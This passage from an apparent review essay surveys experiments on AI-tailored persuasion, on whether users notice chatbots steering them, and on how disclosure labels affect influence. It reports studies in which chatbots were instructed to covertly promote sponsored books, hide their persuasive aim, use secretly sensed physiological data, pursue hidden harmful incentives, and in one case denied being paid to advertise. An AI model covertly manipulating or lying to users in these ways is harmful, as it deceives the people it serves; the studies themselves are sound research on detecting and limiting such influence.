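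The donation results were more favorable to tailoring, but the gain of 2.6 percentage points on a ten-cent bonus is about a quarter of a cent. The charities were also competing for the same ten cents, so part of one appeal's gain may have been money that would otherwise have gone to another charity, not money the reader would have kept. The choice of writer mattered about as much as tailoring, since GPT-4.5's appeals drew 13.3 percent of the bonus and people's appeals drew 10.5 percent. Comparing tailored text by GPT-4.5 with generic text by a person would therefore combine the two effects.

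A sender who infers people's profiles will get some of them wrong. If a correct profile adds $a$ to the effect of a generic message, a wrong one subtracts $b$, and a share $p$ of profiles are correct, the average gain from tailoring is

$$pa - (1-p)b$$

In the donation figures, $a$ is 2.6 and $b$ is 0.1, so tailoring would help on average even if most profiles were wrong. The ratings of GPT-4.5's appeals give an $a$ of about zero and a $b$ of 0.39, so tailoring would not help even if every profile were right. Most real errors would probably weaken a message by less than $b$, because a sender rarely gets everything about a person backwards.

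### Matching a message to a personality

Xu and colleagues suspected that tailoring often fails because it changes the argument as well as the style. They had GPT-4 write pairs of messages in Chinese about flu vaccination and smartwatches, with one message for people high in a personality trait and one for people low in it. Participants read both messages in a pair and said which they found more persuasive.

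When the model could choose its own content, only one of the four combinations of topic and trait, vaccination and conscientiousness, showed a matching effect. The smartwatch text for people open to new experiences praised "a timepiece of art" and neglected the watch's functions. The researchers then told the model to mention the same practical functions in both versions. With the core content fixed, matching effects appeared in nearly every combination, and a third experiment with five other topics found them in 16 of 18 tests.

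If they are right, some earlier tailoring failed because it weakened the argument. But a matching effect in this design only means that people high in a trait leaned further towards the version written for them than people low in it did, and they may still have preferred the other version. For the flu vaccine, participants as a whole preferred the down-to-earth text to the one for people high in openness. In the second experiment, this general preference was about as large as the gap between more open and less open readers, so even the more open readers probably leaned towards the down-to-earth text on average. An agency that sent them the other text because it matched their personality would have chosen the less persuasive message.

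Xu and colleagues found that, for many topics, readers of all kinds preferred the same style, such as sociable wording for a music festival and warm wording for disaster relief. The experiments had no neutral version of the messages, so they cannot show whether matching a message to a personality works better than writing well about the topic.

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment more relevant to the anxious parent. GPT-3.5 wrote one-line phone advertisements for people high in openness or in neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel negative emotions. In a study of 400 people, open readers rated the product in the advertisement written for them 4.14 out of 5, while other readers rated it 3.71. The advertisement for neurotic readers did no better with them than with other readers (3.84 against 4.00). Since these figures compare different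 people reading the same text, open readers may simply have liked the phone more. Still, the neuroticism result gives an agency reason to doubt that writing to people's worries will make its advertisements more effective.

### Hidden incentives and hidden sensors

The studies so far used openly persuasive messages or debates. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested tailoring when the persuasion was hidden. Their 1,035 participants asked a chatbot for everyday advice about matters such as money, health or relationships. The researchers gave some chatbots a secret incentive to do something harmful, such as steer people towards spending, or something prosocial, such as point out cheaper alternatives. Half of the chatbots also had a detailed profile of the participant's personality, moral values, life goals, work and income.

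Harmful incentives moved people's beliefs in the intended direction by 10.4 points out of 100 with a profile and 9.7 points without one. Prosocial incentives barely moved them in either case. Shen and colleagues suggest that people may already have held the prosocial beliefs, which left little room for change. That explanation is plausible, and it means the difference may depend more on people's initial beliefs than on whether the incentive was harmful or prosocial.

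The result is less decisive about tailoring than it looks. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the effect of a profile in the harmful conditions between a loss of 4 points and a gain of 5. This rules out a very large effect, but a profile could still increase a shift of 10 points to 15. The chatbots without profiles could also respond to what participants typed and the mood they expressed, so a stored profile may add little to what a conversation already reveals.

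Shen and colleagues also asked four language models to predict how far each person's belief would move after reading the conversation. Adding the person's demographics and personality scores did not improve GPT-4o's predictions, and only one of the four models improved noticeably. A model that cannot use a profile to predict how someone will respond is unlikely to use it well when choosing an argument.

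Physiological data might be more useful for tailoring than questionnaire answers. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset while GPT-4 Turbo argued against their opinions. In some conversations, the headset secretly sent the model their heart rate and pupil size during each reply. Participants rated the chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness when it had these data and 2.33 when it did not. Across all four conversations that each person held, opinions moved towards the chatbot's side in 53 percent of those with sensing and 26 percent of those without.

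These are large differences by the standards of this research, but the comparison has a serious flaw. When the researchers switched off the sensing, they also removed the instructions to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt to it, so the two chatbots had different prompts as well as different data. With sensing on, the chatbot asked fewer questions and made more direct statements, which could have made it more persuasive whether or not it inferred anyone's state correctly. A better control would keep the instructions and give the model another person's heart rate.

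The advantage in ratings shrank to 0.33 points after the researchers told participants about the sensors. But the researchers always told them halfway through the session, so they could not separate the effect of disclosure from the effect of having already held two conversations. The study had only 24 participants, recruited through a university, so even the 1.42-point difference needs to be replicated.

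### How much does tailoring add?

Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, argues that people worry too much about tailoring. He replotted the data from the paper that warned of a "manipulation machine" and found that matching advertisements to readers had a tiny effect compared with two other differences. Some advertisements were much more persuasive than others for everyone, and some readers found all the advertisements much more persuasive than others did. He concludes that campaigns should look for messages that persuade everybody. That is difficult because political professionals are no better than the public at predicting which messages persuade.

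Others accept that the average effect is small but think it is more useful to ask when tailoring works. Chloe Wittenberg, one of Tappin's co-authors, told MIT News that it was important to understand "not just whether microtargeting is effective, but also when". Xu and colleagues similarly look for conditions under which a matching effect appears, such as fixed core content. On this view, tailoring could bring useful gains on some subjects and losses on others, even if its average effect is near zero.

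The sceptics have the better evidence on text that a language model tailors from a short profile. Hackenburg and his co-authors used by far the largest samples and compared tailored messages with generic ones from the same models. They found little or no benefit from tailoring in both 2024 and 2025. The studies that report clearer gains often lack a generic message for comparison or vary something besides the tailoring. The second donation experiment avoids both problems and found a clearer gain, but the first did not find the same gain.

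Tappin's result is harder for the sceptics to dismiss, because his tailored advertisements beat the best single one. His tailoring may have succeeded because his model had learned from thousands of people's responses which advertisement worked on whom, whereas GPT-4 had only a description to work from. If so, tailoring could become more effective when senders have good records of how similar people responded. No experiment described here has tested this with generated text, and a defender of the conditional view would need to run one after predicting where the gain will appear.

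### What a short experiment leaves out

Most of these experiments lasted a single session and measured opinions within minutes. Participants supplied a few facts about themselves, often on a questionnaire, and the model used them once. A commercial assistant might have months of conversations, purchases and location data. It could learn that a person agrees to things late at night or trusts advice that mentions a particular friend, and it could try again if a message failed. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that memory, repeated contact and a growing relationship might change how vulnerable people are.

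Rand makes a related point about feedback. A company that sells goods online sees who buys and can keep improving its choice of messages, whereas a political campaign seldom learns how a particular person voted. Short survey experiments also provide little such feedback, even when they test advertisements for products.

Paid participants also read whatever the researchers give them. Outside a study, a tailored subject line might get a busy person to open a message they would otherwise ignore, and a survey would miss that effect. It would also miss the irritation of someone who gets a tenth message that seems to use too much personal information. More data could even make tailoring worse if the model gives weight to details irrelevant to the decision.

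A long trial would still need a group that receives generic messages. If a company improved its tailored messages every week for a year but left the generic ones unchanged, the tailored messages might be more persuasive only because the company had worked on them. The company would have to use feedback to improve both kinds of message, but use data about the individual only for the tailored ones.

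### What a small effect would mean for the ethical tests

By definition, a nudge predictably changes behaviour. If a generic message would have made the parent just as likely to book, then tailoring the message to her was not a nudge, although the wording may still have been one. The tests for nudges would then apply to the reminder but not, strictly, to the tailoring. It would be odd for the agency to escape criticism for this reason, since it would have searched her records for signs of anxiety and gained nothing by it.

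The publicity principle works better here. The smaller the benefit of tailoring, the harder it is for the agency to justify collecting the data, inferring people's worries and occasionally sending a message like the one to the widow, and the less it loses by giving tailoring up. It could instead test several generic reminders, publish the best one and send it to everybody, so that any recipient could see what the others had read. If tailoring led to one more vaccination for every hundred people, the agency would have a stronger case, but it would need a trial that included a group receiving a generic message to show this.

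Token transparency does not depend on the size of the effect. Bovens wanted watchful people to be able to catch a government that exceeds its mandate, and a government can exceed its mandate even with methods that barely work.

A small effect from tailoring would, however, change which messages deserve the closest attention. In the largest experiments, training and instructing a model to persuade increased persuasion more than giving it personal data did, and those gains came with less accurate claims. Comparing a generic message with a neighbour's copy will not expose a false statistic that appears in both.

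## Experiments on whether recipients notice they are being steered

In-principle token transparency depends on whether a watchful person can spot the influence. You might notice three separate things: that someone is trying to persuade you, what they want you to do, and that they tailored the message to you. The parent in the flu example can notice everything except the tailoring. Someone who asks a shopping assistant for a good novel may miss all three.

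### Choosing a book with a biased assistant

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested steering in shopping with 2,012 American e-book readers. Each participant picked one book from a catalogue of nearly 5,500 Kindle titles, expecting to receive it. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so without any influence, participants would pick a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

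One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. Everyone else talked to an assistant running on one of three American models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro) or two Chinese ones (Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2). The assistant showed five books at a time, one of them sponsored. In the plainest of the four chat versions, the sponsored book came first but had its normal description. In the other three, the researchers instructed the model to persuade people to take the sponsored book. In one of these, they also added a warning and a "Sponsored" label, and in another they told the model to avoid detection.

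| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Correct share of the books they named | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion, label and warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
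| Chat with concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

The share of people who chose a sponsored book changed little when a chat replaced the search page, but more than doubled when the model was told to persuade. The five models were about equally effective. They wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, connected it to what the shopper had said they liked, and added caveats to the other books. Shoppers chose a sponsored book more often in conversations with more of these caveats, but this is only a correlation, because the models adapted their tactics to each shopper.

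Most shoppers reported no bias, even though they could compare all five descriptions and so had better evidence of steering than someone who reads a single flu message.

When the models concealed their persuasion, they became more even-handed, the difference in length fell to 29 words, and the share of people choosing a sponsored book dropped by about 20 percentage points. That share was still 14 points higher than in the chat without persuasion, but the share who reported bias was not reliably higher. A sender can evidently give up some influence to become much harder to detect.

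### What the detection figures measure

After choosing, participants answered whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then picked out the books that the system had seemed to favour. Their accuracy score was the share of those books that really were sponsored, and anyone who had reported no bias scored zero. The average under plain persuasion is therefore roughly the share who reported bias multiplied by how often they were right:

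$$0.223 \times 0.801 \approx 0.179$$

The score is low mainly because few people reported bias. Those who did could usually tell which books the assistant was promoting. Some reports probably reflected general suspicion, since about 11 percent of people reported bias even when nobody had written persuasive descriptions. In the search version, people who reported bias also did little better than guessing when they named the promoted books.

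The wording of the question also matters. The researchers had warned everyone in the labelled group that the chatbot would promote some books, yet 60 percent of them said they had noticed no bias. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the label without connecting it to what the assistant wrote. Some participants may also have thought that an openly sponsored recommendation was not biased. The figures may therefore understate how many people realised that the assistant was steering them towards a particular book.

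### Keeping the book after learning the truth

Participants could then keep their book or exchange it for one dollar. Between 30 and 39 percent kept it, with no reliable difference between versions, so people the assistant had persuaded seemed to value their choice as much as anyone else. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine conviction. It may also reflect how harmless the steering was, because the sponsored book was chosen at random from a handful of popular titles that matched the shopper's request. The result might be different if the assistant steered people toward bad books.

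The researchers next told participants which books were sponsored and let them decide again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three versions with persuasion, by 3.2 points in the chat without it, and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points in the search version. Under plain persuasion, only about 152 of 404 people had kept their book before learning this, and 26 of them, or about one in six, now gave it up.

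The labelled group's share fell by the same amount, although these participants already knew about the sponsorship. The debriefing described the experiment as a study of manipulation by AI, so they may have learned something from it that they had not learned from the label. That description alone may also have put some people off their book.

Before they learned any of this, participants rated their experience with the persuasive assistant at 4.16 out of 5, compared with 3.85 for the search page. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations with models that favour one side of an issue, also warns that users' satisfaction may hide a system's influence. A company that waited for complaints or poor ratings would probably not find out that its assistant was steering people.

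### Brands inside ordinary answers

People can also notice the words that steer them without recognising their purpose. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave 179 people a chatbot for tasks such as planning a trip or writing a story. For some participants, the chatbot worked products into its answers, using a profile it built from the conversation. Depending on the version, between 67 and 88 percent of these participants noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant thought a mention of Marvel was just relevant to their story. Others mistook the advertisers' links for references to credible sources. About half of those shown a "sponsored" label said they had not noticed it.

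Some experienced users spotted the advertising at once, "because most LLMs do not do that". This contrast with other chatbots will become less useful as a clue if chatbot advertising becomes normal, although people may also learn to expect it.

Another participant became suspicious and asked the chatbot whether anyone was paying it to advertise. The participant reported that it said no. Unlike a school's fruit display, a chatbot can give a false answer to someone who suspects it is steering them.

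### Training people to recognise targeted advertisements

Neither of these experiments measured whether people noticed that a message was fitted to them. In *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues (2021) tried to teach people to notice this. In their first experiment, 284 British women looked at ten advertisements for beauty products. Half were designed for extraverts, with slogans such as "Love the spotlight", and half for introverts, with slogans such as "Beauty isn't always about being on show". The researchers explained that the advertisements targeted different personality types, and asked each woman whether each advertisement was targeted at her.

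Guessing would give the right answer half the time. Women who had first completed an unrelated questionnaire were right 64 percent of the time. Those who had instead completed a short questionnaire about extraversion and seen how they compared with other people were right 90 percent of the time. In a second experiment, the extraversion questionnaire helped even without the feedback, but reading a description of extraversion did not.

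This is a problem for the public register of nudges that Ivanković and Engelen propose. The register might include the fact that the health agency writes differently to anxious people, but a parent who has never thought about whether she is anxious might not connect this with the message she received.

Her task would also be harder than the one in the experiment. The women knew that the advertisements were targeted, had only one trait to consider, and saw the versions meant for both kinds of people. Every woman saw all ten advertisements, so none had been chosen for her, and a correct answer meant only that an advertisement suited her personality.

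A hypothetical example shows how much this difference matters. Suppose a woman who has had the training sees 100 advertisements. Advertisers tailored ten of them to her personality. The other 90 are the same for everyone, and half of those happen to suit her. If she is 90 percent accurate at judging which advertisements suit her, she will flag nine of the ten tailored ones, about 40 that suit her by chance, and four or five that do not suit her. Only about one in six of the advertisements she flags was tailored to her.

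### Noticing the tailoring and moving anyway

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, studied tailoring that was much easier to see. They asked 240 Americans with some investing experience to rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. The figures were real, but the researchers hid the companies' names. Participants then discussed the companies with GPT-5.4 and ranked them again. The model argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance, rotating through all six possible orders.

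The model connected its arguments to the lives and values of half the participants, mentioning facts such as their job, age or household. Separately, it matched its style to the personalities of half the participants. Every version used the same evidence and sequence of arguments, so the experiment can compare tailored messages with generic ones, a comparison that many studies of tailoring lack.

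Participants noticed when the AI's advice referred to their lives. They gave an average rating of 5.57 out of 7 when asked whether the advice seemed tailored to them and drew on information about them, compared with 3.39 among participants whose advice lacked these references. They also reported that the AI had influenced them more, and they could see its aim because the screen showed its ranking beside their own. Yet 59.2 percent of them changed their ranking, compared with 35.0 percent of the others, and they ended up closer to the AI's ranking on average. Matching the model's style to participants' personalities had no reliable effect on their decisions. Neither kind of tailoring reliably changed how correct, trustworthy or likeable people found the AI.

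This is a clearer gain from tailoring than most experiments have found, but nobody had money at stake, and the three companies were similarly attractive, so their order was easy to change. When participants instead rated how likely they were to invest in the company the AI favoured, the rating rose by about the same amount with or without the references to their lives.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that recognising influence is different from resisting it. People noticed the tailoring and changed their minds, but the experiment cannot show whether noticing gave them some protection, because the instruction that made the tailoring visible also made it more persuasive. Researchers could separate these effects only by giving two groups equally tailored arguments and making the tailoring obvious to just one of them. If the other group changed their views more, noticing would have helped people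 resist.

Recipients can also notice tailoring and have a good reason to follow the advice. An investor close to retirement should care about how soon an investment might pay off. But the researchers had assigned the rankings in rotation, so the model would have used the same investor's age to support whichever ranking it received. This is close to what Klenk means by influence that is indifferent to revealing reasons, and investors can't detect that indifference just by noticing that a message mentions their age.

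Participants who disagreed most with the AI at the start moved furthest towards it, even though they judged its advice less correct. Rahman and colleagues take this as a sign that sceptical people may still not resist the AI's influence. Part of the explanation is that people who start further away have more room to move. The share of the available distance that people covered did not depend on where they started.

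### Whether a watchful person could do better

Low average detection does not show that such steering fails Bovens's test, which requires only that a watchful person could discover it. It is more direct evidence that the steering fails full token transparency and Hansen and Jespersen's criterion, since both also concern ordinary recipients.

The minority who noticed are more informative for Bovens's test. Nobody had asked the book shoppers to look for bias, yet 22 percent of those who faced plain persuasion reported some, and about 80 percent of the books they named were the right ones. A shopper looking for bias could probably have detected the persuasion and its aim. Plain persuasion may therefore pass the test even though most people missed it.

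Concealed persuasion is a closer case. Its detection score was about six points higher than in the chat without persuasion. If that means that six people in 100 really detect it, a group of 50 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them, since

$$1 - 0.94^{50} \approx 0.95$$

One alert person could be enough for Bovens's aim of keeping a government under control, because that person can warn the others. But a warning only helps people who face the same steering. In the experiment, different shoppers saw different sponsored books, so telling the next shopper which book to distrust would not have helped much. The same is true of messages that a model tailors to each recipient. One alert person would also not satisfy Bovens's other aim, that people who object to nudging should be able to unmask each nudge for themselves.

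The evidence on tailoring itself is less encouraging for the test. Wei and colleagues, who developed the chatbot that secretly used people's heart rate and pupil size, asked four researchers to judge its replies without telling them how the replies were produced. The researchers identified adaptation to the speaker's emotion in 251 of 252 judgements when the model had both the data and an instruction to use them, and in 18 of 252 when it had neither. Yet a participant in the main study, who knew about the sensors by then, "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". The researchers were apparently better placed to notice the adaptation because they were specialists and read replies from several versions of the system, whereas each participant had only their own conversations.

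None of these experiments properly tested in-principle token transparency. To do so, researchers would tell participants to expect tailoring, train them to spot it and pay them for correct answers. They would mix tailored messages with generic ones of the same quality, and check whether the best participants repeatedly did better than chance. If even the best participants could not tell the messages apart, that kind of tailoring would fail Bovens's test, however attentive the public became.

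### Whether noticing protects anyone

In the book experiment, the label and warning raised the share of people who reported bias from 22.3 to 39.9 percent, but the share who chose a sponsored book fell only from 61.2 to 55.5 percent. A rough calculation suggests that the experiment cannot show whether noticing bias helps people resist it.

Suppose that noticing protects people completely, so that those who report bias choose sponsored books only as often as people in the chat without persuasion, 26.8 percent of the time. To produce the overall figure of 61.2 percent under plain persuasion, everyone else must have chosen them about 71 percent of the time. With the label and warning, the overall figure would then be

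$$0.399 \times 26.8 + 0.601 \times 71.1 \approx 53.4$$

The actual figure of 55.5 percent is close to this. If noticing gave no protection, the figure would have stayed at about 61 percent, but the difference between 61.2 and 55.5 is small enough to be due to chance. The results therefore fit complete protection about as well as none. Labels may have failed mainly because so few people connected them with what the assistant was doing.

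Knowing the subject may protect people more than knowing that someone is trying to persuade them. In the investment experiment, 52.0 percent of the less experienced investors changed their ranking, compared with 38.6 percent of the more experienced ones. The less experienced investors also said the AI had influenced them more. The difference in changed rankings is not statistically reliable once the researchers correct for the number of comparisons. Still, it fits De Marco and Douglas's example of Jacob, who resists the snack display because he knows what he wants to eat, not because he recognizes that the display is meant to steer him.

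Noticing that they are being steered can also let people object. In the study by Tang and colleagues, about 18 participants questioned the chatbot about its advertising, and several told it to stop. The GPT-4o version tended to prioritize these requests over advertising, while the GPT-3.5 version had difficulty leaving the advertisements out. A parent who noticed the tailoring in a one-way text message could not object by replying and would need another way to refuse it.

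## Experiments on what happens when the influence is disclosed

Bovens expected nudges to weaken once people know about them, so he did not ask for a sign beside the food disclosing the nudge. If he is right, disclosure reduces a sender's influence, and the health agency has a reason not to disclose its profiles. Researchers have tested his claim by telling some people about a nudge and comparing their choices with those of people who were not told.

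### Disclosed defaults and food displays

Michaelsen (2024) reviewed these experiments in *Transparency and nudging*. Most of them test defaults, options that take effect unless a person chooses otherwise. For example, participants might get a form with a donation already selected, and some of them also read a notice pointing this out. In nearly all the experiments, the notice made no significant difference to what people chose.

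Two field studies come close to testing Bovens's billboard. In both, researchers moved healthier food to more prominent places, in one case at a train station, and found that disclosing the move did not measurably change what customers bought.

Only one experiment with a default and real stakes found that disclosure weakened the nudge. Gråd and colleagues gave participants a 50-cent bonus and made donating to charity the default. Of the participants who saw no disclosure notice, 62 percent donated part of the bonus, compared with 50 percent of those who read one. If 50 percent would have donated without any default, the notice eliminated the default's effect, but if 38 percent would have, half of the effect survived.

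Disclosure can also seem to strengthen a nudge. Paunov and colleagues took a notice from their earlier research on defaults and tested it separately. The notice changed behaviour slightly more than the default did, and the two together had a larger effect than either alone. The notice evidently persuaded people as well as informing them.

Michaelsen calls the combination of a nudge and a notice disclosing it a "double nudge" and considers it a general weakness of the research. When a notice leaves people's choices unchanged overall, knowing about the nudge may have put some people off while the notice's tone or apparent honesty won others over. The notices also differ in content. One survey of the research found nine things that notices disclose, and some notices don't mention the nudge's aim.

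Many participants also don't take in the disclosure. In several studies, only about half or fewer correctly answered a simple multiple-choice question about it. In two experiments by van Rookhuijzen and colleagues, about a third of people noticed a default (a preselected option) without a disclosure, and almost 60 percent noticed it with one. Suppose that noticing a default completely cancels its effect. The default would then work on two thirds of people without the disclosure and on 40 percent with it, so its average effect would fall by only about 40 percent. A small experiment could easily miss a drop of that size, even though the default worked only on people who didn't notice it.

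Michaelsen also notes that the researchers are usually the ones doing the nudging, and often benefit from it, for instance when the default is to answer extra questions without pay. Participants from online panels need the researchers' approval to get paid, so they may read a notice as an instruction. The stakes are usually low too. One exception is a study in which Bruns and colleagues nudged people to give away €8 of a €10 fee, and a notice did not significantly weaken that nudge either.

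Michaelsen concludes that Bovens's claim is wrong if it means that telling people about a nudge makes it less effective. The claim could still be right about people who understand the nudge, since few studies checked whether participants did. Michaelsen suspects that the effect of disclosure depends largely on whether the nudge fits what people already want. When people chose features for a hypothetical apartment, for example, disclosure made them less likely to accept luxury features but not environmentally friendly ones. Likewise, a parent might care a lot that the agency had steered her toward booking a flu vaccination if she had decided against it, but might not care if she had already been meaning to book one.

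These results are only a rough guide to tailored messages. A default can work on someone who never thinks about it, but the effect of a written argument depends partly on what readers believe about the evidence and about whoever is presenting it. A disclosure can change what readers believe about the presenter even when the argument stays the same.

### Telling people that an AI is speaking

Identity disclosure is the simplest kind to test. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read a GPT-4o message supporting a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Everyone assigned the same policy read the same message. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

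The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Readers who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points more than those who saw no label, with a margin of error of just under two points. The label might therefore reduce the effect by up to about a fifth, but probably not by more. The label gave readers new information, since only 31 percent of those who saw no label thought an AI had written the text, compared with about 95 percent of those who saw the AI label.

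Unlike other readers, older readers responded less well to the AI label than to the human one. Gallegos and colleagues chose policies on which few people have firm views, and their messages relied on evidence and expert opinion. They think a label might matter more for messages that sound personal or are tailored to particular groups.

Labels seem to make little difference in conversations too. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra and was told to persuade people using facts and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them. It moved opinions by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no disclosure, and by 13.1 points among people who were told they were talking to an AI. The second group saw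 this disclosure on a card before the conversation and a banner throughout it, with a label that the European Commission designed for AI-generated content.

In this case, people learned almost nothing new from the label. Among those who saw no label, 98 percent knew they had talked to a chatbot, and nearly 30 percent wrongly remembered seeing one.

Telling people that they are talking to an AI might even help the sender persuade them. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Tomaino explains that they saw little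 point in trying to change an AI's mind.

These experiments compare an AI label with a false claim that the speaker is human, so they do not show that a chatbot is more persuasive with the label than with no statement about its identity. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also cite an experiment in which conversations were about equally persuasive whether people thought they were talking to a human or an AI. Still, a rule that only requires an AI to identify itself would probably do little to protect the parent in the flu example, who would learn that an AI wrote her message but not that it had a profile of her.

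### Telling people that a message fits their personality

Disclosing the tailoring would give her that information. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested a version of this disclosure with political advertisements that had appeared on Facebook in the UK. A language model scored how strongly each text would appeal to people who are open to new experiences. The researchers then recruited people who scored especially high or low on openness and had each of them rate the persuasiveness of 15 advertisements on a five-point scale.

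Ten of the fifteen advertisements matched the participant's personality. Five of those ten, chosen at random, had a warning on top that participants had to close. In the first study, the warning included an explanation of psychological targeting and its dangers. For the second study, the researchers shortened it to say that the advertisement "appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you" and was probably a result of such targeting. They moved the explanation to the instructions, which also said that a browser extension had compared the text with the participant's answers to an earlier personality test. They also added a question to check that participants had understood. The third study repeated the second with people who had never taken part in the team's research on targeting.

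| Study | Participants | Advantage of matching advertisements | Reduction when the warning appeared | Share of the advantage left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 666 | 0.215 points | 0.026 points | 88% |
| Second | 432 | 0.149 points | 0.033 points | 78% |
| Third | 669 | 0.171 points | 0.063 points | 63% |

The reduction was statistically significant only in the third study, and barely so. Carrella and colleagues conclude that the warning had no meaningful effect, because the reduction in every study, including its margin of error, fell within a range that they treated as practically zero. But that range extends to 0.126 points, which is most of the advantage that the warning was supposed to remove. In the third study, the reduction was more than a third of the advantage and still counted as practically zero.

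The warning reduced the advantage in every case. On a simple average, it removed about 0.04 of 0.18 points, or a little under a quarter. This result supports the paper's title, since the advantage clearly did not disappear, but it is weaker evidence that warnings are useless.

The experiment also differs from the flu campaign in several ways. The advertisements without a warning were either matched or mismatched, so part of the measured advantage may come from mismatched texts putting people off. The researchers used existing advertisements rather than having a model write new ones. They also measured how persuasive people found each text, not whether it changed their opinions. Carrella and colleagues consider it possible that a reader might take the warning as a personal recommendation. They add that participants may have minded less because the profile came from their own answers to an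 earlier survey, whereas people tend to object more when a company infers their traits from what they do online. The agency inferred the parent's profile from online activity.

### Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also tested disclosing the chatbot's intent. A third group saw the AI label together with a statement that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion" and the position it would argue for. The disclosure also quoted the opening of the chatbot's actual instructions and explained that it would use facts and expert opinions and had been told not to mention its goal. People had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds, and a banner restated the chatbot's purpose during the conversation.

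Opinions in this group moved by 6.3 points, about half as far as in the other two. The researchers estimate that the disclosure reduced persuasion on all 60 issues, by varying amounts. About 79 percent of the group correctly remembered the disclosure afterwards. If it affected only those people, it reduced the shift in their opinions by about 8.6 points, leaving about a third of the original effect.

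People who saw the instructions did not leave the conversation early. They wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no disclosure, and 15.5 percent openly disagreed with the chatbot at least once, compared with 7.1 percent of those who saw no disclosure. They also found the conversation more manipulative, though they were not noticeably angrier. Transparency apparently made the influence easier to resist here, although De Marco and Douglas doubted that it reliably does so.

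The chatbot was the same for everyone and received no personal data, so the experiment cannot show how people would react to learning that they had been profiled. The disclosure also combined several pieces of information. People may have discounted the chatbot's arguments because it was taking a side, or because somebody had told it to hide this. The second reason would not apply to a campaign that was open from the start.

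*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) provides some evidence on the effect of disclosure. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans talked with a language model about housing policy or other political questions. Some first read a short warning that language models can sound confident, can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side. The warning did not mention that a model might be told to hide its goal, yet it reduced the change in people's opinions by about 46 percent. When a more specific version of the warning is included, the overall reduction is 48 percent.

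The more specific version, which the researchers tested only in the second experiment, added that this particular AI would argue for or against a named position. It reduced opinion change by 3.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the general warning, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In Bovens's terms, the general warning provides type transparency, while the specific one comes closer to token transparency. Type transparency worked about as well in this experiment, but people read the general warning immediately before the conversation, when they were almost certain to apply it. A notice that the health agency published on its website in September would probably have less effect on a parent who got a message in November.

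The figure of one half also depends on how the results are averaged. Orchinik and Rand calculated the percentage reduction for each topic or style of argument and then combined the percentages. When they combined the reductions in points instead, the average reduction was 2.06 points, compared with an average shift of 8.42 points without a warning. That reduction is closer to a quarter, although the two averages probably weight the two experiments differently.

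### What disclosure does to the sender's reputation

A sender might accept a weaker effect but worry about how people will judge the campaign. In the chatbot experiment, showing people the instructions lowered their ratings of how acceptable the campaign's methods were by 0.34 points on a seven-point scale and raised their willingness to penalise the campaign by 0.35 points. The AI label had neither effect.

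Even so, seeing the campaign's instructions to its chatbot, which told it to conceal its purpose, did not turn most people against the campaign. For someone with no strong view on the policy, the researchers' model gives an average acceptability of about 4.8 with the label alone and 4.5 with the instructions, where 4 is the middle of the scale. Support for penalties stayed slightly below the middle.

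The timing of a disclosure may also matter. Some of the experiments on defaults that Michaelsen reviewed found that telling people about a nudge beforehand did not harm their view of the nudger, while two found that people thought worse of the nudger when they learned about it afterwards. If the same is true of tailored messages, the agency has a practical reason to tell the parent about the profile before a journalist does. However, the chatbot experiment shows that early disclosure can also damage a sender's reputation, at least when it reveals a plan to hide something.

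### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

A longer experiment provides the strongest evidence against the idea that hidden influence generally works better than open influence. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some, the chatbot secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

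Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation shifted them by 0.36, roughly ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points respectively.

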